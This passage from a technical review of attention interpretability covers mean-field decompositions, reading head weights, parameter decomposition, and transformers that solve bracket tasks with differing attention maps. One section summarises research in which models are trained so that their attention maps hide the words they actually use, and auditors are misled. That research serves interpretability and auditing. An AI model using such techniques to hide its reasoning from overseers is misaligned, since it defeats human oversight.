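An accurate prediction of the average vector for "bank" says little about "bank" in a particular sentence. For this, Adler and colleagues use a second average, the context-conditional mean field, which takes into account which words are present. They first divide P_st by the average number of tokens of type t available to a query of type s. The result, W_st, is the typical attention per occurrence. For a text X that contains type t n_t times, the typical weight is then

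Â_st = n_t W_st / Σ_u n_u W_su,

where the sum runs over all the types in X up to the query. Dividing by the sum makes the typical weights add up to 1.

For example, suppose a head processes "the muddy river bank" and the query is at "bank". Each word carries a transformed value, which in this example is a single number. Only the value of "river" differs from its corpus average:

| Key | W | Typical weight | Observed weight | Average value | Value in this text |
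|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| muddy | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| river | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 2 | 3 |
| bank | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |

The observed weight of 0.70 on "river" consists of a typical part of 0.50, which this head would usually give "river" when it appears with these words, and a context-specific part of 0.20. The typical part depends on the other words in the input. If "river" and "bank" were the only words, it would be 0.20/0.30 = 0.67, and an observed weight of 0.70 would be almost entirely typical.

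The head writes 0.05 + 0.10 + 2.10 + 0.15 = 2.40. With typical weights and average values it would write 1.50. Adler and colleagues split the difference into unusual routing and contextualised values:

z − ẑ = Σ_t (A_st − Â_st) v_t + Σ_t Â_st (v_t − μ_t),

where A_st is the observed weight, v_t is the value in this text and μ_t is its corpus average. The routing term is −0.05 − 0.05 + 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.40, because the head attended more to "river" than usual. The value term is 0.50 × (3 − 2) = 0.50, because "river" carried something unusual. Together they account for the difference of 0.90.

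The total is exact, but how it is split between the two terms depends on a convention. It would be equally valid to multiply the difference in weights by the average values and the difference in values by the observed weights, which would give terms of 0.20 and 0.70. Either way, more than half of the difference comes from a change in the value, which the attention map doesn't show.

The term "context-specific" can also mislead, because the mean field ignores word order and so makes the same prediction for "the muddy river bank" and "river the muddy bank". A head that always attends to the previous token therefore departs from the prediction on almost every text, although its behaviour is completely regular.

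To compare whole heads and prompts, Adler and colleagues define the deviation as 1 minus the cosine similarity between z and ẑ. They measured it in GPT-2 on several kinds of prompt, averaged over all heads. They also replaced what every head wrote with its mean-field estimate and measured the rise in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct next token:

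| Prompts | Deviation | Part from routing | Part from values | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, partly repeated | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 9.19 |
| Five examples of a task | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 9.90 |
| Web text | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens, no repetition | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.82 |

Deviation was highest on repeated tokens, where the model has to use the context to predict the next token. But it was as high on meaningless tokens as on ordinary text, even though the replacement slightly improved predictions on the meaningless tokens. Adler and colleagues suggest this is because random combinations of words are unlike the corpus used to compute the averages. An unusual map may therefore reflect unusual text without helping the prediction.

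On web text, the loss rose by 2.36, which means the correct token typically became about 11 times less likely. This is a much larger drop in performance than the 8% average that Hassid and colleagues found, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the models, tasks and averages were different, and here there was no new classifier to adapt to the change.

### Replacing attention early and late in training

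Adler and colleagues did the same kind of replacement in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 points in each model's training. At each point they calculated new averages, replaced the output of every head in every layer, and measured the loss on 100,000 tokens of other text. They made the replacement only where the query was one of the 1,000 most common token types, which cover about 65% of positions. Extending it to 4,000 types, or 80% of positions, didn't change the pattern.

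Up to about step 100 of training, the replacement changed the loss by only a few thousandths, even though training had already lowered the loss by more than 3. At this stage, a model's predictions barely depend on anything in its maps that the averages miss, including word order. From about step 128, the increase in loss from the replacement grew sharply, and it kept growing through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in Pythia. This growth began at the same step in all three models, despite their very different sizes.

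Early in training, average attention could replace a head's actual attention because the heads weren't yet very selective. A head's typical attention varied between token types by a factor of only about 1.5, roughly as one would expect from random matrices, compared with more than 20 by the end of training. The averages hardly changed before step 128, and the early improvement came from other parts of the model. The early success of average attention therefore doesn't mean that the heads first learned average habits and later refined them.

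After the induction heads had formed, replacing attention with its average raised the loss by a growing amount, while the heads' deviation from their averages levelled off in the smallest model and fell somewhat in the larger two. The models therefore relied more on the deviations even though these weren't growing. At the end of training, the three models had similar losses with average attention, but the larger ones had clearly lower losses with their own attention. Adler and colleagues conclude that the advantage of larger models comes from context-dependent processing. Some of the increase in loss late in training may also occur because the replacement gives later layers inputs that never occurred in training.

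### Which heads deviate most and least

To rank the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, Adler and colleagues first averaged each head's actual and predicted outputs over all texts for each query type, and only then compared them. This removes departures that cancel out over many texts. A previous-token head therefore gets a low score, because the words that usually precede a given word are a matter of corpus statistics. The twenty heads with the highest scores were:

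| Role | Number of heads |
|---|---|
| Moving information about position | 5 |
| Copying names, as in the prompts about Mary and John | 5 |
| Moving other content | 4 |
| Induction | 3 |
| Unclear | 3 |

Head 9 in layer 9, which attends to the right name in both name orders, ranked eleventh. For this head and the other name-copying heads, contextualised values contributed more to the deviation than unusual routing did. For the induction heads, unusual routing contributed more, because their attention depends on repetition in the text and not on particular words.

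The labels for the four content-moving heads are tentative. Adler and colleagues examined the texts on which each head deviated most and decoded some of the vectors. For one head, all eight top examples pointed to the document's topic. As with the neurons in BERT, the most extreme examples from one corpus may suggest too narrow a role.

The lowest scores included four previous-token heads and four heads that detect repeated tokens. A low score doesn't mean that a head is unimportant, since induction heads depend on previous-token heads but are at the opposite end of the ranking. Adler and colleagues suggest, as a general reason, that the earlier head applies the same rule at every position, while the later head uses the result in a way that depends on the text. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a head that writes very little can still score highly if it writes in an unexpected direction.

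Adler and colleagues tested more directly whether large deviations matter for the output. They averaged each head's deviation vector over prompts with five examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then added the averaged vectors of ten heads to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B on prompts without examples. With the ten heads whose deviation vectors were longest, the model gave the right opposite for 76% of the test words, but the right capital for only 1% of the countries. When they instead used ten heads chosen by patching, the model got 91% of the capitals right.

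## Reading the weights without any input

A head's matrices determine how it responds to any set of residual stream vectors, so in principle one could read its general behaviour from them without choosing a text or averaging over a corpus. But their rows and columns have no labels. Researchers supply labels by multiplying the matrices by vectors with a known meaning, such as word embeddings.

### Token tables in the first layer

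In the first layer, leaving position aside, each residual stream vector is just the embedding of its token. If e_s is the embedding of token s, a query from token s and a key from token t always have the score

e_s^T M e_t / √d.

Calculating this for every pair of tokens gives a table of the head's preferences, with a row for each possible query token and a column for each possible key token. Elhage and colleagues made such tables for their one-layer transformers. The output-value matrix similarly gives the table of effects that they used to find copying heads. A model computes the logit of a possible next token r as the dot product of the final residual stream vector with a learned vector u_r. Attending to token t with a weight of 1 therefore adds

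u_r^T W_O W_V e_t

to the logit of r.

For example, suppose a model knows only the words "dogs", "cats" and "chase", with embeddings (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In one head, M/√d has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying the query "chase" by this matrix gives (1, 0), whose dot product with "dogs" is 2. The full table of preferences is:

| | Key "dogs" | Key "cats" | Key "chase" |
|---|---|---|---|
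| Query "dogs" | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Query "cats" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Query "chase" | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If W_O W_V has 0.5 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and each u_r equals the word's embedding, the table of effects is:

| | Logit of "dogs" | Logit of "cats" | Logit of "chase" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending to "dogs" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attending to "cats" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attending to "chase" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

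These tables give the head's map and its effect on the prediction for every text in this vocabulary. In "dogs chase", the last row of the map is 0.881 and 0.119, and the head adds 0.881 × 2 = 1.76 to the logit of "dogs". In "cats chase", the row is 0.731 and 0.269, and the head adds 0.73 to "dogs" and 0.37 to "cats".

The second example also shows why positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies. The only non-zero eigenvalue of the table of effects is 2.5, but attending to "cats" raises the logit of "dogs" more than the logit of "cats".

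Reading the two tables together gives patterns of three tokens: an earlier token, the current token and a next token that becomes more likely. For example, Elhage and colleagues found "Israel", then "K", then "nes", as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. A researcher who picked texts by hand might never have tested this case.

The tables can also reveal a head's mistakes. If a head makes "mind" more likely in "keep in mind" and "bay" more likely in "keep at bay", it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Suppose "in" and "at" both give "keep" an attention weight of 0.8, and full attention to "keep" would add 2 to the logits of "mind" and "bay". Both logits then rise by 1.6 after either preposition, because the effect of attending to "keep" doesn't depend on the current token. Elhage and colleagues report that such errors were very common in their tables.

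However, the tables are very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each head has two tables of 2.5 billion entries. As with attention maps, one can compare scores only within a row. An entry may also be small only because another head already does the same job. Elhage and colleagues compare this kind of understanding to understanding a giant linear regression, where the method is clear but nobody can keep all of it in mind.

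### Position, normalisation and later layers

Layer normalisation causes no difficulty in the first layer if the vectors contain only embeddings, because one can normalise every embedding once before making the tables. But if the model adds position vectors to the embeddings, the score also has terms that involve position, as in the "red, blue" example, and the token table leaves them out. In GPT-2, the scale factor from normalisation also depends on the sum of the embedding and the position vector, so the table is only approximate.

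Rotary position encoding adds no position vectors to the residual stream, so the first-layer tables stay exact. But the query-key matrix and the table of preferences differ at every distance between tokens. For texts of up to 512 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the tables for a single head would have more than a trillion entries.

In later layers, the embedding is only one part of the vector. In a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward parts, again leaving normalisation and position aside, the vector at position j in the second layer is

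x_j = e_j + Σ_h Σ_k α^h_jk f_h(e_k),

where h runs over the first-layer heads, e_k is the embedding of the token at position k, and f_h is head h's output-value matrix applied to it. Substituting this into a second-layer score gives

s_ij = e_i^T M e_j / √d + Σ_h Σ_k α^h_jk (e_i^T M f_h(e_k) / √d) + terms with earlier heads on the query side.

The expression in brackets depends only on the weights, so it too has a token table. But α^h_jk comes from the first-layer map, which depends on the text. With 12 heads in the first layer, the query and the key each have 13 parts, so a second-layer head has 13 × 13 = 169 tables, weighted by the first-layer maps. If the model also has feed-forward layers, their non-linear function prevents the sum from being multiplied out in this way.

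The expansion is still useful when the earlier map is predictable. If a first-layer head always attends to the previous token, its term on the key side becomes e_i^T M f_h(e_(j−1)) / √d, which compares the current token with the token before position j. In an induction head, this table should favour pairs of identical tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model and found that the tables of all its induction heads, and their tables of effects, had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the researchers needed attention maps to find out that the first-layer head attends to the previous token.

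They also used the size of matrix products to measure how strongly second-layer heads read from each first-layer head. Because of a programming error, their original figure showed only one first-layer head that mattered. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Scoring heads for chosen operations

The tables of effects may still be informative in deeper models if a middle-layer vector retains enough of its token's embedding. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested this with a method called MAPS. They define an operation by a list of token pairs, such as "France" and "Paris" for mapping a country to its capital. A head's score is the share of pairs (s, t) for which t's entry is among the k largest in row s of the head's table of effects. With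 k = 10, if the list has 40 countries and the right capital is in the top ten for 12 of them, the score is 30%.

They count a head as implementing an operation if its score reaches 15%, a threshold they chose after comparing trained heads with random ones. k is 10 for most operations, or 25 in the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. A token picked at random from 50,000 would be in the top ten 0.02% of the time, so 15% is far above chance. To find heads that suppress an answer, they look for it among the smallest entries instead.

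Elhelo and Geva scored every head in six models (GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B) for 20 operations. These covered simple manipulations such as copying a name or giving a word's first letter, facts such as capitals, grammar such as past tenses, and translation into French and Spanish.

They then checked whether the scores matched what the heads do when the model runs. They used prompts such as "This is a document about England", took each head's output at the last position, and tested whether it favoured "London". The table gives the correlation between the two kinds of score across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B, for some of the operations:

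| Operation | Last position attends only to itself | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Copying names | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Country to language | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 |

When the last position attends only to itself, the test shows whether the embedding is a good substitute for the real vector in the middle of the model, and for most operations it is. Some operations have lower figures under ordinary attention because MAPS leaves out where the head attends. The method also worked for most names that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, although the scores come from single tokens.

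Ablation showed that the heads affect the output. In Pythia 12B, setting the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads reduced it only to 95%. Accuracy on other tasks hardly changed. The effect was less specific for comparative adjectives, where accuracy fell from 91% to 20% but accuracy on other tasks also fell, from 92% to 63%. These tests removed up to 150 heads at once, so they show that the group contains heads the model needs, but not that it needs each one. In the Llama models, the drops were often smaller.

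MAPS also identified all the name-copying heads that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 small with prompts like the one about Mary and John. It found 25 more heads with similar operations in that model and 46 more in GPT-2 medium. Elhelo and Geva suggest that these heads may be active in tasks nobody has studied yet. But 25 is more than a sixth of the heads in GPT-2 small, and the table of effects shows only what a head would write if it attended to a name. A head that never attends to names could have the same table, so the additional heads are only candidate name copiers until someone checks where they attend.

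The method can also start from a head instead of an operation. For each head, Elhelo and Geva selected the 30 tokens whose embeddings the head's output-value matrix lengthens by the largest factor. They listed each token's five largest effects and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It found one in 62% of the heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. One such head turns "day" into "month" and "month" into "year". Human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. GPT-4o found fewer patterns in early layers, which may write information for later layers that doesn't correspond to any output word. Operations involving position or idioms are also hard to express as pairs of tokens.

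### Tables of features

A sparse autoencoder provides labels that suit later layers better than words do. Replacing the embeddings with feature directions gives a table with the entries

φ_a^T M φ_c / √d,

the same fixed numbers that appear when one splits a score into interactions. The signs of these entries helped Kamath and colleagues tell concordance heads from discordance heads. A table of effects can similarly compare W_O W_V φ_a with the features of a later layer. Once the autoencoder exists, both tables need no text, although training the autoencoder requires a great deal of it. Singular vectors of M avoid this training but have no labels.

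A dictionary of 16,000 features gives 256 million entries per head, and the largest ones may matter little. Each entry is the contribution to the score when both features have an activation of 1. An entry of 0.1 contributes 20 if the activations are 10 and 20, while an entry of 1 contributes only 2 if the activations are 1 and 2. Two features may also have a large entry but never occur in the same text.

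Reading a head's weights shows what the head would do with any given vector, but not which vectors the rest of the model produces. Suppose M has a singular value of 50 for a pair of directions that no residual stream vector contains, and a singular value of 2 for a pair that most vectors contain. Ranking by size would put the first pair above the second, even though the first never affects an attention map.

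A table computed from the weights doesn't depend on which texts a researcher chose. The BERT neurons whose meaning seemed to change between datasets would have the same weights for both. A table can therefore suggest behaviour that a corpus lacks, but researchers still have to run the model to find out how often it occurs.

### Splitting the weights into subcomponents

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use text to find the parts of the weights that a model relies on, and then study those parts directly. They trained a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. They then wrote each weight matrix in the layers as a sum of subcomponents plus a small remainder:

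W = Σ_c b_c a_c^T + Δ.

Each subcomponent responds to one direction a_c in its input and writes along one direction b_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they need not be at right angles to each other.

A helper network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the subcomponents and this network together, to meet several requirements:

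1. Few subcomponents should be important at any position.
2. Each should be important on as few positions as possible, which discourages it from combining unrelated functions.
3. Weakening the unimportant ones, in any combination and by any amount that their importance values allow, should leave the model's output nearly unchanged.

The method cannot try removing every combination of subcomponents, so it samples some combinations at random and searches for others whose removal does the most damage. Testing combinations matters because subcomponents can cancel each other out. If one adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the logit by 3. The method therefore counts both as important.

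The result had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which about 205 were important at an average position. Keeping only those with an importance above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The output also broke down when the search for harmful combinations ran for 160 steps or more, so the importance values don't capture everything the model does. But the number of subcomponents in use stayed nearly constant when the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight, whereas the features of comparable methods kept splitting into narrower ones as their dictionaries grew.

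For attention, the subcomponents give a much smaller table than tokens or features do. Suppose query subcomponent c responds to the direction a_c and writes b_c^h into the queries of head h, and key subcomponent m does the same with a_m and b_m^h. Leaving out the remainders, the score in head h is

s_ij = Σ_c Σ_m (a_c · x_i)(a_m · x_j)(b_c^h · R^(j−i) b_m^h) / √d,

where R is the rotation for a single step. In the second layer of the model, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents were in use, which makes 720 pairs. Many had a recognisable meaning. One key subcomponent responded to the word "it", for example, and another to punctuation and line breaks.

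### Behaviour spread over several heads

The directions a_c and a_m in this formula are the same for every head, so a single pair of subcomponents can act in all the heads of a layer. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most query and key subcomponents in the second layer had some weight in every head, and none was confined to one. This alone is weak evidence, since the training does not discourage subcomponents from spreading over heads.

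Stronger evidence comes from a previous-token head in that layer, which gives about 60% of its attention to the token before. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent were important on nearly all tokens, and their interaction, computed from the weights, was strongest at short distances in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed this query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on average attention.

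The same query subcomponent also interacted with the key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks. This pair made heads attend to earlier punctuation, a few tokens back in some heads and many tokens back in another. These heads included the previous-token head. When the previous token is a comma, both pairs can contribute to the same cell of that head's attention map, and the map doesn't separate them.

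A query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" was more concentrated, acting mainly in one head, where it interacted with the key subcomponent for "it". This pair responds to phrases like "it is", but the head also attended from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

*Weights Read and Write Features* presents another way of splitting weights and applies it to GPT-2 small.

The 2026 paper concerns a head that attends to the previous token on the prompt about Mary and John. Editing subcomponents that are active only on some tokens changed the attention from "went" to "John" more than editing those that are active on almost every token. The head therefore seems to respond partly to the name, although its attention map looks purely positional.

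Given "The princess lost", the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. In the last layer, information that the subject is female moves from "princess" to "lost". The query and key subcomponents behind this attention are active on almost every token, so the model attends to "princess" largely because it is the previous word. The value subcomponents select the information about gender. An attention map with a heavy line between the two words would misleadingly suggest that the head attends specifically to people whose gender matters.

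Labelling heads one at a time can miss behaviour that is spread across them. Suppose a pair of subcomponents shared by all six heads in a layer raises the previous token's score from 0 to 0.5 in each head, while the other nine available positions stay at 0. Each head then gives the previous token a weight of 0.155, compared with 0.100 for equal attention. The whole layer favours the previous token, but no head would reach the threshold of 0.20 that Bayat Makou and colleagues used for previous-token heads. Ablating one head would remove only part of this behaviour, and would also remove part of any other behaviour the head contributes to.

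The heads in such a group may collect different information from the same recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the second-layer heads' output-value matrices respond to, giving more weight to directions in which the model's vectors vary more. The overlap was about what they would expect from random matrices, or slightly lower. One head's map therefore seems to cover only part of what the layer moves.

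Even so, the division into heads isn't arbitrary. Each head has its own softmax, so more weight on one position leaves less for the others in that head but doesn't reduce the weight available in other heads. For layers without rotary encoding, the theorem that Tran and colleagues restate also ties a layer's behaviour to the query-key matrices of its individual heads. But explaining one head's map may require subcomponents that also act in the other heads, though the evidence so far comes mostly from one layer of a small model.

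## Models that do the same task with different maps

Researchers have studied tasks with a known correct algorithm and found models that solve the same task with very different attention maps. A map therefore may not show which algorithm a model has learned.

### Brackets and the expected map

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that learn to continue strings of brackets. (They call a method myopic if it examines one part of a model, such as a single map or weight matrix, without considering the rest.) A string is valid if its brackets close in the right order, so "({})" is valid and "({)}" isn't. The valid strings form a Dyck language.

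A program can process such strings with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the matching closing bracket arrives. After "({}", only "(" is left, so the next closing bracket must be ")". One would therefore expect a transformer to have a stack-like map, in which each position attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. Ebrahimi and colleagues observed maps like this in 2020, and Shunyu Yao and colleagues supported them with a mathematical analysis in 2021.

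### Why matched pairs must cancel

Wen and colleagues first worked out what a two-layer transformer needs to predict strings of any length perfectly. They assumed that the first layer gives each position a vector that depends only on its bracket's type and nesting depth. The second layer then has to find the last unmatched bracket.

Inserting a matched pair doesn't change what can come next. For example, "({}" and "({}{}" both allow ")" or a new opening bracket. The contributions of the two brackets in a pair should therefore cancel. Let o and c be the first-layer vectors of an opening bracket and its closing partner. Let r and r' be the vectors of any two closing brackets that leave at least one bracket open, and let M be the second layer's query-key matrix. The balance condition is

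(r − r')^T M (o − c) = 0.

The difference between the scores of o and c is therefore the same whichever of these closing brackets supplies the query, so the two brackets of a pair always receive attention in the same ratio.

To see how the cancelling works, take the string "({}", with the query at the last bracket. Suppose the transformed values are (1, 0) for the outer "(", (0, 1) for the inner "{" and (0, −2) for the inner "}". If the exponentials of the scores are 1, 2 and 1, the attention weights are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and the head's output is

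0.25 (1, 0) + 0.50 (0, 1) + 0.25 (0, −2) = (0.25, 0).

In the model that Wen and colleagues analyse, layer normalisation rescales this output to length 1 before adding it to the residual stream, so the result is (1, 0). (The example leaves out the start token and one other step of the normalisation.) If the outer bracket were "{" with a value of (−1, 0), the result would be (−1, 0), and later parts of the model could tell the two cases apart. Quite different maps give the same result if the values differ too:

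| Map for "({}" | Weight on "(" | Weight on "{" | Weight on "}" | Value of "}" | Output after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-like | 1 | 0 | 0 | any | (1, 0) |
| Unequal | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | (0, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

In the second row, the largest weight is on a bracket that has already closed and has no bearing on the answer.

If the pair doesn't cancel, the model fails on long strings. Suppose the exponential for "{" is 1 instead of 2 while the value of "}" stays at (0, −2). Each inner pair then adds (0, −1) before rescaling. After one pair, the rescaled output is (0.71, −0.71) if the outer bracket is "(" and (−0.71, −0.71) if it is "{". After 100 pairs, the outputs are (0.01, −1.00) and (−0.01, −1.00), which are almost the same.

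The proof generalises this example. Insert β copies of a matched pair into any string that ends in a closing bracket with something still open. Before rescaling, the head's output is proportional to

v + β (exp(s_o) f(o) + exp(s_c) f(c)),

where v is the contribution of the original string, s_o and s_c are the scores of the inserted brackets, and f gives the transformed value. If the expression in parentheses isn't zero, it dominates as β grows, and the rescaled output no longer depends on v. But the right answer depends on the last unmatched bracket, which affects the output only through v. The expression must therefore be zero, so

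s_o − s_c = log(‖f(c)‖ / ‖f(o)‖).

The right-hand side doesn't involve the query, so the score difference must be the same for every query, as the balance condition states.

### Uniform attention is enough

Uniform attention satisfies the balance condition because every score difference is zero. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers and no position encoding can generate bracket strings of any length, up to a fixed nesting depth.

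The first layer measures the depth by counting. Let opening brackets have the value (1, 0), closing brackets (−1, 0) and the start token (0, 1). For "({" the average is (0.67, 0.33), and for "({}" it is (0.25, 0.25). The ratio gives the depth, which is 2 for the first string and 1 for the second. Without the start token, "({" and "({({" would have the same average.

In the second layer, the matched pairs cancel and the unmatched brackets remain, each depth in its own direction. The feed-forward part, which comes after attention and isn't covered by the map, then picks the deepest one. A stack-like model makes this selection with its attention weights instead. Wen and colleagues also trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these reached more than 99% accuracy.

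The theory gives a weaker result for a standard GPT layer, where normalisation comes after the head's output has joined the residual stream. Wen and colleagues say a similar condition is still necessary there but no longer sufficient, because the unmatched brackets' share of the average shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer.

They also prove an approximate version for models that are nearly perfect on strings of length N. In these models, the amount left over from a matched pair is at most a constant divided by N, relative to the contribution of a short string without the inserted pairs. But the theorem requires an extremely small error, because the prediction must be accurate for even the rarest string. With two types of bracket, an even chance of opening or closing, and at most four open at once, the shortest length it covers is 33, and the mean squared error would have to be below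 about 2 × 10^−40. Trained models have far larger errors, so the evidence about them has to come from experiments.

### What ordinary training finds

Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. There were two types of bracket, and at most four could be open at once. All the models predicted the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention maps were not stack-like.

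To measure how much the maps differed, they trained models from 40 random starting points and added up the squared differences between the cells of each pair of maps. The test string had four nested pairs of one type followed by four of the other. The average differences were:

| Models | Average difference between maps |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position encoding | 2.27 |
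| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random maps, for comparison | 2.85 |

The standard models' maps therefore differed almost as much as random ones, but the random maps are not an upper limit, because their rows spread attention over many positions. Two rows differ by 2 if each puts all its weight on a different position. In further experiments on strings that could end before all brackets were closed, the average difference was 14.51 without position encoding and 11.92 with it. Some of these models attended mostly to the current position and others mostly to the first.

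The variation also depended on the layer. In one set of three-layer models, the average difference was 0.07 in the first layer, 5.07 in the second and 24.06 in the third, compared with 3.33 for random maps. The first-layer maps agreed because they were all close to uniform, and they showed little about the task.

The low figure of 0.24 shows that a restricted architecture can make maps repeatable. But changing the learning rate or the first layer's encoding of type and depth altered the maps again, and most were still not stack-like. A map that recurs in every training run may therefore reflect the setup more than the expected algorithm.

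Wen and colleagues also tested the models on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Accuracy was much lower than on short strings, so high accuracy on short strings didn't mean that the models had learned a general rule. Models that violated the balance condition more tended to be less accurate on the long strings. To reduce the violations, the researchers put nested matched pairs in front of a string during training and penalised any change in the model's predictions for the original string. This improved both balance and accuracy on long strings. When strings could break off early, the penalty still helped, but the size of the violation no longer predicted accuracy.

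Maps that look meaningful can mislead too. A one-layer model trained to copy its input reached over 90% accuracy while its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. That pattern doesn't explain the copying, which needs no attention because the residual stream already carries each token to the output at its own position.

It is also unclear whether heads with recognisable patterns matter more than others. In 2019, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled single heads in BERT and found that the most important head in a layer usually had no readable pattern. But when Voita and colleagues used gates to prune heads from a translation model, most of the remaining heads had recognisable roles. Wen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the remaining heads in Voita's model could adapt during training.

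### Two models that share a weight matrix

Examining a single weight matrix instead of an attention map doesn't remove the problem. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers can share a chosen weight matrix and still compute different functions.

Their proof starts with a large transformer whose weights are random. Pruning it means setting some weights to zero and leaving the others as they are. Wen and colleagues show that, with high probability, one can prune a wide enough random transformer with 4L layers until it closely approximates any given transformer with L layers. The construction has these steps:

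1. Prune two layers of the random transformer to imitate each layer of the target, which uses 2L layers.
2. Prune the other 2L layers so that they pass their input on almost unchanged.
3. Arrange the layers so that the chosen matrix is in one of those that pass their input on.
4. Do the same for a second target with a different function, pruning the chosen matrix in the same way.

The two pruned models then have an identical matrix at that place, so nobody could tell from it which function either model computes.

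The theorem is about which models can exist. Training doesn't normally produce a model by deleting random weights, and the theorem doesn't show that half the layers of a trained model do nothing. The proof uses a modified layer normalisation that pruning can switch off. Most importantly, the two models share one matrix but differ in others, so the theorem doesn't rule out comparing several matrices together. Elhage and colleagues do this when they multiply a head's matrices by those of earlier heads and by the token embeddings.

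### Training a model to hide what it uses

The bracket models came from ordinary training. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) deliberately trained models whose maps give the wrong impression. They chose words that a model needed for its task and added a penalty for attending to them:

penalty = −λ log(1 − a),

where a is the total attention weight on those words and λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when a is 0.5 but only 0.01 when a is 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary only had to attend differently from an existing model, while this penalty targets particular words.

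In one task, the models had to decide whether a short biography was about a man or a woman, and the pronouns gave the answer away. With λ = 1, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy without pronouns | Ordinary training: accuracy, attention to pronouns | With penalty: accuracy, attention to pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention directly over word embeddings | 66.8% | 100%, 99.2% | 99.2%, 0.8% |
| Recurrent network | 63.3% | 100%, 96.8% | 100%, under 0.000001% |
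| BERT, highest weight in any head | 72.8% | 100%, 99.7% | 99.8%, under 0.0001% |

Models without access to the pronouns do much worse, so the penalised models must still use them, though in different ways. The recurrent network passes information from the pronouns to neighbouring words before it applies attention. When Pruthi and colleagues set the trained network's attention to the pronouns to zero, it still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly.

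The embedding model can't do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. Instead, it had made the pronouns' vectors much longer. A vector with a weight of 0.8% would have to be 124 times as long as one with a weight of 99.2% to contribute as much. As with attention sinks, the map shows the weights but not the lengths of the vectors.

Pruthi and colleagues trained models to copy or rearrange sequences while penalising attention to the token that each output depends on. The resulting maps varied with the random starting point. Some were off by one or two positions, and others put all the attention on the first position. For reversing a sequence, attention to the right token fell from 94.1% to 0.01%, while accuracy stayed at 99.8%.

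The penalty reduced performance in some tasks. In English-to-German translation, reducing attention to the corresponding words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the BLEU score from 24.4 to 20.6. In a sentiment task, the two simpler models lost much of their accuracy, but BERT lost almost none. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the simpler models had too few parameters to be accurate while avoiding the penalty.

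A further experiment tested whether people would notice that a model relied on gender. Three graduate students saw highlighted biographies from models that used gender words to predict whether someone was a physician or a surgeon. With ordinary attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the penalised model, they judged that it had influenced none, and they rated the maps almost as trustworthy (2.67, compared with 3.00 for ordinary attention, on a scale from 1 to 4). Three people are a small sample, but their answers agreed almost perfectly. The experiment shows that an auditor can't rely on a map from a developer who has a reason to hide something, though not that ordinary training produces such maps.

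### Many explanations of one network

Analysing whole circuits might avoid these problems. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such an analysis gives a single answer, using feed-forward networks without attention that were small enough to check every possible circuit.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

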